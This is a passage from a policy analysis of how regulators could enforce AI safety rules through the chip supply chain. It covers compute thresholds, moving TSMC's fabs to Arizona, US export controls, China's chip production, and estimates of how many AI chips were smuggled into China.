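If 5 percent of a tax base escapes, the government loses about 5 percent of the revenue, which it can try to collect later with interest. But a dangerous model may do its damage in a single incident, and copies of its weights may be impossible to recall.

Suppose 20 developers could each build a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of escaping the rule. Coverage is then 95 percent, but the chance that at least one escapes is

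1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To bring the total risk below 10 percent, the regulator would have to cut each developer's chance of escape to about half a percent. With only three developers, a 5 percent chance of escape for each would give about a 14 percent chance that at least one escapes. Concentration therefore matters more to a safety regulator than to a tax authority, which can collect from millions of people and tolerate some losses.

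In practice escapes are not random, which could make matters worse. A careless developer has more reason than a careful one to avoid a safety test, because it has more to lose from being tested. Sastry and colleagues also point out that criminals or hostile states could steal a model, and that legal penalties would deter them less than they deter a company.

Partial coverage still helps. Many harms from AI, such as fraud or leaks of personal data, grow roughly in proportion to how much people use unsafe systems, so a rule that covers 80 percent of use provides about 80 percent of the benefit of full coverage. Partial coverage also lowers the chance of catastrophe by reducing the number of unregulated projects. But a regulator that cares mainly about the worst cases can't judge a link by its average coverage alone.

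### When the risk moves to another link

An immobile link can still lose coverage if the risky activity stops passing through it. In the coverage formula, immobility keeps L low but does not keep P high. If large data centers carry 95 percent of some risky activity and leak 5 percent, coverage is about 90 percent. If people can later do the same thing on small machines, so that only 30 percent of it still passes through large data centers, coverage falls to about 29 percent, even though no data center has moved.

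Falling prices suggest that this worry is realistic. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes research by Epoch AI, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI performance fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

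At that pace, a harmful task that took $1 million of computing would take about $6,000 two years later, though the real fall could be faster or slower. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score drops about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. These figures all cover running models, not training them, and a good exam score is only a rough sign of what a model could do if misused.

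The hardware needed to run capable models is shrinking too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Sastry and colleagues accept that rules on computing power work poorly for small deployments, especially once weights are public. They argue that regulators should act during training, because a dangerous model must be trained in a large data center before anyone can copy it.

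How well this answer works depends on the kind of danger. If a model is dangerous because it outperforms everyone's defenses, the risk stays near the frontier, where the large data centers are. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, controlling the first model that has it only delays the danger until smaller models have it too.

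### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by the amount of computing used to train them, counted in arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

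*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for compute thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Developers could undermine the first by spreading a training run over several small clusters. Regulators could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have many more sites to find and inspect, and would lose some of the advantage of regulating something large and conspicuous.

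The second condition is already weakening. A developer can improve a model after its main training run, or let it use more computing on each question. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop between those two OpenAI models to a shift toward such later training, although OpenAI probably used more computing on GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations takes only 10²⁴, because the model uses more computing when it runs. The EU, US and UK regimes that Ansari compares have no threshold for computing used at that stage.

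Developers may also stay just below a threshold or misreport how much computing they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing regimes has an independent technical way to check the reported figures. Size thresholds have also caused problems in emissions trading, where two studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that they pushed production toward smaller, unregulated companies that polluted more.

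Experts also disagree on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals would ban training above a set amount of computing, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Governments could use a company's revenue or spending instead of a computing threshold, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists both as common alternatives. A revenue threshold is harder to get around by changing how a model is trained, but it would miss a well-funded startup that has not sold anything yet. SB 53 uses computing to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have additional duties. Ansari considers a computing threshold useful for initial screening, after which regulators need other ways to judge what a model can do and how people use it.

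## Can chip factories be moved or replaced?

Fabs are the last point in the supply chain at which nearly all AI chips are in a few known places. A fab's owner could escape a rule by moving production to another country, and its customers could escape it by buying from a new fab that someone else has built. Either would take years.

### What keeps a fab in place

Most of a fab's cost is its machinery. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine costs around $200 million and is about the size of a bus, and a leading-edge fab needs many of them along with hundreds of other tools. The owner could in principle ship all of this equipment abroad, but only ASML can install and service EUV machines, so the fab could move only to a country where the Dutch government lets ASML work.

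Time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), developing a new manufacturing process, building the capacity and reaching full output takes five to seven years. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the call that customers also need about five years to switch to another chipmaker, because they have to learn the new process, run test chips on it and wait for capacity.

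A fab also can't produce a finished AI chip by itself. It makes dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculations. In a step called advanced packaging, another plant then mounts the dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. Wei said TSMC's packaging lines were so full that they were limiting his customers' growth. A company that moved only its fab would have to ship the dies elsewhere for packaging. TrendForce reported that TSMC sent its first batch of Arizona chips to Taiwan for this step.

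Fabs also depend on experienced staff and nearby suppliers. TSMC planned to send more people from Taiwan to speed up work on its Arizona cleanrooms, according to TrendForce. But suppliers eventually follow a large customer. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports more than 70 semiconductor company expansions in the state since 2020, including by equipment and materials makers.

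### TSMC's move to Arizona

Arizona is the best available test of how fast leading-edge production can move, because TSMC, its customers and the US government have all wanted the project to succeed. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and promised to spend $12 billion (Faisal, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*, 2026). The plan has since grown to $265 billion and 12 fabs and packaging plants. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a groundbreaking in December 2026, but TSMC said it had not added anything to its plan (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

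The table combines dates from GeekRadar and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, July 2026). Lower numbers in the second column mean newer processes, and A16 is newer than N2.

| Arizona fab | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 (4-nanometer class) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building complete; equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
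| Third | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not given | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth | Not given | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years to go from decision to volume production. By then TSMC had been making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan for about two years, so Arizona started a generation behind. Arizona may not make 2-nanometer chips until the end of the decade, although those chips already brought in 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

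All this had a great deal of public funding. The Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production. The law's tax credit is probably worth much more. In 2025, Congress raised it to 35 percent of the cost of buildings and equipment for plants whose construction begins by the end of 2026. This deadline may be one reason TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab in December. The threat of tariffs on imported chips gave the company and its customers another reason to hurry.

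Production in Arizona still costs more than in Taiwan. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs, including those in Japan and Germany, to lower the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, and TSMC's was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The expected loss is an average over everything the company makes. If, hypothetically, the overseas fabs produced a tenth of its output, their margin would have to be 20 to 30 points below that of the fabs in Taiwan. That gap is a rough measure of the location rent that TSMC earns at home.

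The Arizona business has nevertheless survived. Its profit fell 99 percent in the third quarter of 2025, to about $1.3 million, Taiwan News reported, but by July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits again, according to Chen. The City of Phoenix says the Arizona yields, the share of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan. So a leading-edge fab can operate profitably in another country if somebody pays for part of it and is willing to wait for the profits.

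When all the announced fabs are complete, about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips will be in Arizona. Most of the rest will be in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 more fabs and packaging plants. Taiwan would probably still make most of TSMC's best chips more than a decade after the decision to build in Arizona.

This is good evidence about speed, but weaker evidence about how a chipmaker would respond to a safety rule, because TSMC was not trying to escape one. A costly rule would probably affect new fabs first, just as carbon prices have affected new investment first. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 alone, so it could put a lot of new capacity elsewhere. The government that imposed the rule would see little change for about five years.

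### How the United States regulates fabs in other countries

The United States has a small share of the world's most advanced fabs, but its government can restrict whom nearly all of them supply. It does this mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) describes several such rules, each covering a particular combination of products, destinations, buyers or uses.

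Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a fab in Taiwan. No American company is involved in the sale, and the chip will never enter the United States. But the fab uses machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and the designers probably used American software. If the chip exceeds US performance limits, the fab needs a license from BIS to ship it to China. A fab that shipped without one could lose access to American machines, spare parts and software, which no leading-edge fab can currently do without.

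In December 2024 BIS extended the approach to chipmaking machines. The new rules cover certain equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, and equipment containing essential parts, such as chips, that nobody could make without that technology. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and almost every chip depends on American tools at some stage of production, so the US government can claim authority over a great deal of foreign equipment.

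The United States has been reluctant to use that claim against its allies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have export controls of their own. Those governments often adopt matching controls six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies order years' worth of machines, and Japanese sellers charge extra for fast delivery. When Patel and colleagues wrote, neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could still reach China through a third country.

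South Korea's memory exports show how much a delay can weaken an export control. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in that month, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly in total. By their figures for memory per chip, those 7 million stacks were enough for roughly 860,000 Huawei Ascend 910C processors. A safety rule with a long notice period could have a similar effect. If Congress announced a testing requirement 18 months in advance, developers would have a reason to finish their riskiest training runs before it took effect.

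A government can use an immobile part of the supply chain in another country to enforce its rules only as far as that country agrees. American officials can't inspect the records of a fab in Taiwan without Taiwan's consent. Taiwan also has its own aims, and requires TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing process on the island. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have cooperated on keeping advanced chips from China partly because they share some of Washington's security concerns. They might be less willing to help enforce an American testing requirement against a developer in a country such as France.

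The law behind the rule also fits export bans better than safety duties. Congress authorized export controls to protect national security and advance foreign policy, above all by limiting other countries' military potential. BIS could probably justify refusing chips to a foreign developer whose models helped people build weapons. It would have a harder time using export law to make a California developer run safety tests, since selling a chip from Arizona to California isn't an export. Heavy use of the rule would encourage foreign toolmakers to stop using American parts, which would gradually weaken the rule.

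### How fast can China replace foreign fabs?

If China can build enough fabs of its own, the effect for a regulator is the same as if it had moved one from Taiwan. The output of Huawei and SMIC is the main test of how quickly this can happen.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, the share is only 6 percent. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) doubles the highest public forecasts of Huawei's production and still finds a share of only 4 percent for 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

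Memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

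The other limit is lithography. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose the same layer of a chip several times with older equipment, which is slower and produces more defects. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's newest chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China may be quicker because it knows the method works and can study ASML's older machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV production before 2030.

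Others think that Huawei's output could grow much faster. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies. With enough memory, they calculated, Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. In *Escape Velocity*, the analyst firm Futurum expects China to make the next generation of advanced memory by 2028. It also reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue rose almost 14-fold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. But Huawei reportedly earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in all of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The two figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the sales came at the end of the year. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026.

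These forecasts disagree less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues also thought memory was the bottleneck, and predicted that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. If Epoch AI's figure is right, that prediction was too low because Huawei found a substitute: about half of its 2026 chips are a new model that uses slower, more widely available memory. The model suits some tasks better than others, but Huawei began mass-producing it little more than a year after the HBM controls began. Even if Huawei had made 5 million 910Cs and each had matched an H100, which they don't, the total would have been only 22 percent of Nvidia's.

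This comparison with Nvidia is the right one for export controls, which aim to keep China behind, but a safety regulator should care more about absolute amounts of computing power. A developer using a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, at 40 percent of the rated speed would complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 33 days. In practice it would probably take longer, since Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips. But practice can solve this problem, and controls on foreign fabs would not prevent that.

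Chinese output could also grow quickly while staying far behind Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. This is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. Control over today's fabs therefore delays China for years, but not permanently.

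A testing rule would put far less pressure on developers to replace foreign fabs than the export ban puts on China. China's government also wanted a self-sufficient chip industry long before the ban. But an American or European developer could buy Chinese chips once enough were for sale abroad.

### Dies and machines that got through

Some advanced chips have evaded export controls without anyone moving or replacing a fab. TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors, according to Patel and colleagues, even though US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Huawei had ordered them through other companies. This came to light in 2024, after a research firm took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose product matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

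The dies were a tiny part of TSMC's output, but the rule targeted Huawei, which owed much of its production in 2024 and 2025 to them. Leakage was therefore very high relative to the targeted activity for as long as the scheme lasted. The fab's location made no difference because TSMC did not know who would end up with the dies.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still getting other chips from TSMC through shell companies in 2025, including processors for data center servers and parts for the networks that connect AI chips. This would free up capacity at SMIC for AI chips. The claim is their own judgment, and outsiders can't easily check it.

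Chipmaking machines have also reached China in violation of export controls. In February 2026, Applied Materials, one of the largest American toolmakers, agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for shipping ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without licenses. Ion implanters alter the electrical properties of silicon by firing charged atoms into it. The US government had put SMIC on its Entity List, which requires special licenses for exports to the companies on it, in 2020. BIS (2026) found that in 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The 56 shipments were worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to a misunderstanding of the regulations.

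Applied Materials' penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. If a company earns a hypothetical 30 percent profit on an illegal sale, the expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the chance of a full penalty is above 15 percent. Managers also risk their jobs, and the employees responsible for these shipments no longer work at Applied Materials. But the penalty came about four years after the last shipment, and a fine doesn't recover the machines.

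Most safety duties would also fall on large companies. The Applied Materials case suggests that such companies sometimes break rules, but that a regulator can catch them and collect penalties.

### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded to the Huawei scheme in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries (fabs that make chips for other companies) to check whom they are really supplying. Before the rule, a front company could describe its order as an ordinary chip, and the foundry had limited reason to doubt it.

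The rule reverses the burden of proof. It presumes that any chip made with a process of roughly 16 nanometers or better is a restricted data center chip that needs a license, unless the evidence points the other way. As BIS (2026) notes, the original version gave fabs three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorized under the rule.
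- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

Transistor counts are useful for enforcement because they are hard to fake. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the company that packages a chip can see roughly how much silicon goes into it, so a front company can lie about its owners far more easily than it can hide 50 billion transistors.

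Designers that are authorized but not yet approved face extra scrutiny, including quarterly reports on their orders, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes. Most are companies headquartered in Taiwan or in countries friendly to the United States. BIS has extended the deadline to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026. After that date an applicant can remain authorized for only 180 days.

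The rule gives fabs a role like that of employers in the Danish audit experiment, but a fab that reports a suspicious customer loses a sale. The presumption corrects much of this incentive problem, because a fab that can't establish who designed a chip or what it contains needs a license to ship it. The presumption doesn't solve the problem for a fab in China, which has no reason to apply American rules.

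For a while it was unclear how far the rule applied. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a separate set of AI export rules, which it had issued the same week as this one. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China warned that this left it unclear whether a fab like TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Huawei had obtained its dies through a similar gap.

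BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that fabs and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The same regulation, which also covers remote access, formally repealed most of the unenforced export rules but kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

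Checking the parent company stops a Chinese group from avoiding the stricter treatment just by registering a design subsidiary in Singapore. The group could still pay someone with no visible connection to it to own the design company, so the fab has to find out who controls a customer as well as where it is registered. Tax authorities have the same difficulty with residence rules.

The rule also stops applying once a legitimate designer has its chips. Nvidia is an approved designer, so the presumption doesn't hold up its orders, and smugglers can still divert the finished chips. A safety regulator could use the information the rule generates. If fabs and designers reported every advanced chip by type and quantity, a government would know how much new computing power was produced each quarter, and roughly how much of it later went missing.

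## How many AI chips escape export controls?

AI chips become easy to move once they are fabricated and packaged. An eight-chip server fits on a pallet, costs several hundred thousand dollars, and may pass through distributors, freight companies and warehouses in several countries before anyone switches it on. US rules have kept the most advanced chips from legal sale in China since October 2022, but some still get there, and nobody can count them directly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, which is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

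This covers only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal at the time.

### Two estimates of the same flow

Every smuggled chip must leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips separately at each of these points.

Epoch AI's diversion model starts with smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists have described, excluding attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many were newer, more powerful models. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, then raises it because some smuggling, probably most of it, never comes to light. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from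 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale model starts with sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. Both figures are very uncertain, with ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. Values from the middle of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, give 120,000 chips for the year. Including chips that some Chinese companies import without a dealer brings the total to about 145,000. Over both years, the full model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

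Epoch AI gives the diversion model more weight, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both models allow for a small chance of very high totals, and averaging random draws from the two pushes the median up and narrows the range. The combined estimate therefore looks more precise than the evidence justifies. The models also share some evidence, because journalists followed a few of the same chips from smuggler to buyer.

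### How much smuggling goes unnoticed

The diversion estimate depends mostly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, partly because studies suggest that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another.

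The table gives a simplified estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China at different detection rates. Epoch AI thinks that between half and all of the servers in its largest case reached China, and between none and all of the missing chips in the second largest. Taking the midpoint for both gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents across all known cases, or about 153,000 after removing a fifth for inaccurate reporting. The table divides this by each detection rate. It assumes that China has another 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and that the world has 22 million, which is roughly what Epoch AI's percentages imply.

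| Smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's computing power | Share of the world's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 56% | 7% |
| 25% | 610,000 | 34% | 3% |
| 60% | 255,000 | 18% | 1% |
| 80% | 190,000 | 14% | 1% |

Applying one detection rate to every case may overstate the total, because large schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones. The two largest cases account for about nine-tenths of the known chips, and a 25 percent detection rate implies that three more chips went unnoticed for each chip in those cases. But one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, so detection may catch up with smuggling that looks successful today.

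### Other estimates

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. CNAS, a Washington think tank, modeled two routes: shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy large numbers and send some on to China. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities sellers gave implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered those quantities patchy and probably unreliable.

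An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later extended the CNAS figure to 2025. Epoch AI compiled the medians in the table and the 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |

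These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model took its assumptions about Chinese dealers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or how much they sell, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, avoided such assumptions by counting only what it could find in records (C4ADS 2026). Chinese procurement documents showed universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together come to roughly 500 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch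 AI's total. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the documents. The records are good evidence that smuggling occurs and of which countries it passes through, but they are almost no help in estimating its scale.

### Three percent or a third

The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. Leakage is the share of what a rule targets that gets through anyway. The export ban targets the computing power that China would have bought without it, and nobody knows how much that is. If it were 4 million H100-equivalents, leakage would be about 17 percent, and the ban would have stopped the other five-sixths. The ban could therefore have worked well by that measure even though smuggled chips became a large part of China's computing power.

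Unlike export controls, a safety rule that required every owner of a large cluster to register it would target most of the world's advanced chips. Losing track of 3 percent of them would leave 97 percent covered at this link.

How much training that 3 percent could support depends on how many of the chips end up together. A smuggler described one large order of 2,400 H100s to reporters. At the speed assumed earlier for Huawei's chips, a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years on that many H100s. On all the chips in the Supermicro case, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, it would take three weeks. A regulator worried about frontier training should therefore care much more about a few big diversions than about dealers who sell a few dozen chips a month.

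Smuggling also depends on how much a rule denies people. In April 2025 the US government began to require licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. When the government eased the restriction in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. Buyers in China may pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips, and few developers would pay that much to avoid a testing duty. But if a government enforced the duty by cutting off chips to developers that refused to test, those developers would be in the same position as Chinese buyers today. They would be fewer, but they would be the developers a safety regulator most wants to reach.

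### What the courts have established

Most of what is known about the smuggling comes from allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. Some have pleaded guilty and courts have entered judgments, but in one case a court excluded key evidence. The cases follow a similar pattern, with a buyer that looks legitimate, a stop in a third country, and falsely described goods.

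The largest prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that they arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives a specific value for only some of the shipments to China, $510 million of servers that arrived in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Wally Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Another defendant, a former head of Supermicro's Taiwan business, remains at large. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

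Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, EconoTimes reports. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so about 600 chips would have entered China. The case is much smaller than Supermicro's, but it matters because Taiwan can arrest people whom American courts can't reach.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most uncertain of the large cases. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Congressional inquiries are examining where the other 50,000 are. Some may have been in storage or in transit. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he did not believe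 Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Acknowledges Affair as Senate Examines U.S. Export Controls* (2026).

The answer will change the national estimates. At a 25 percent detection rate, the total in the simplified calculation above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100-equivalents if every Megaspeed chip is accounted for, and rise to about 790,000 if all the missing ones went to China.

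Completed cases involve far fewer chips. For example, a plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that authorities believe reached China.

### What sellers' checks caught and missed

Sellers are an obvious source of third-party reporting on chips because they know who ordered what and can visit the buyer, but their record is poor. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers were already in China, EconoTimes reports. In an earlier case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff. According to Epoch AI, which still counts the chips as diverted, the visit was meant to ensure that the equipment was properly installed. In a Florida case, prosecutors say the buyer was a real estate company that had never completed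 a real estate deal, which a basic background check might have revealed.

Checks have sometimes worked. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed revealed the gap of 50,000 chips, but not where they were. BIS also stopped shipments to Supermicro's suspicious customer well before prosecutors made the case public.

Sellers have had commercial and legal reasons not to look too closely at their buyers. Like fabs, they lose a sale if they turn a buyer away. Until November 2026, selling chips to a company in Malaysia also generally required no license unless the seller knew that the chips were going on to China or that the buyer was Chinese-owned. Regulators can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but they have to prove it. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang's defense is that Nvidia didn't know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters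 to the company to find out what officials had told it.

Nvidia, the world's largest seller of AI chips, disclosed in its annual proxy statement in May 2026 that it had no chief compliance officer (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*). Its general counsel and other senior executives shared compliance work, and a board committee oversaw it. In November the board set up a separate committee for national security and export controls, which will meet at least four times a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if a bank had complied as badly as Nvidia, regulators would already be inside and many executives would be gone.

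On 30 November Nvidia announced a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security. It also plans to use tracking technology to monitor its exports. All three will report to Huang, who had left the company and returned that month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). The compliance chief will also report to the board, whereas an earlier plan had the role reporting through a committee. An outside adviser, Adrian Balfour, called the double reporting line normal, but said that what matters is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. The arrangement is especially awkward because Congress is investigating Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Three days after the announcement, Huang told the Senate that smugglers were moving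 computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

The same weakness would affect safety rules that rely on sellers, such as a requirement that chipmakers refuse to supply developers who skip their safety tests. A chipmaker that loses money by reporting a customer would have as little reason to check its customers closely as it does now.

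### Licenses for five more countries

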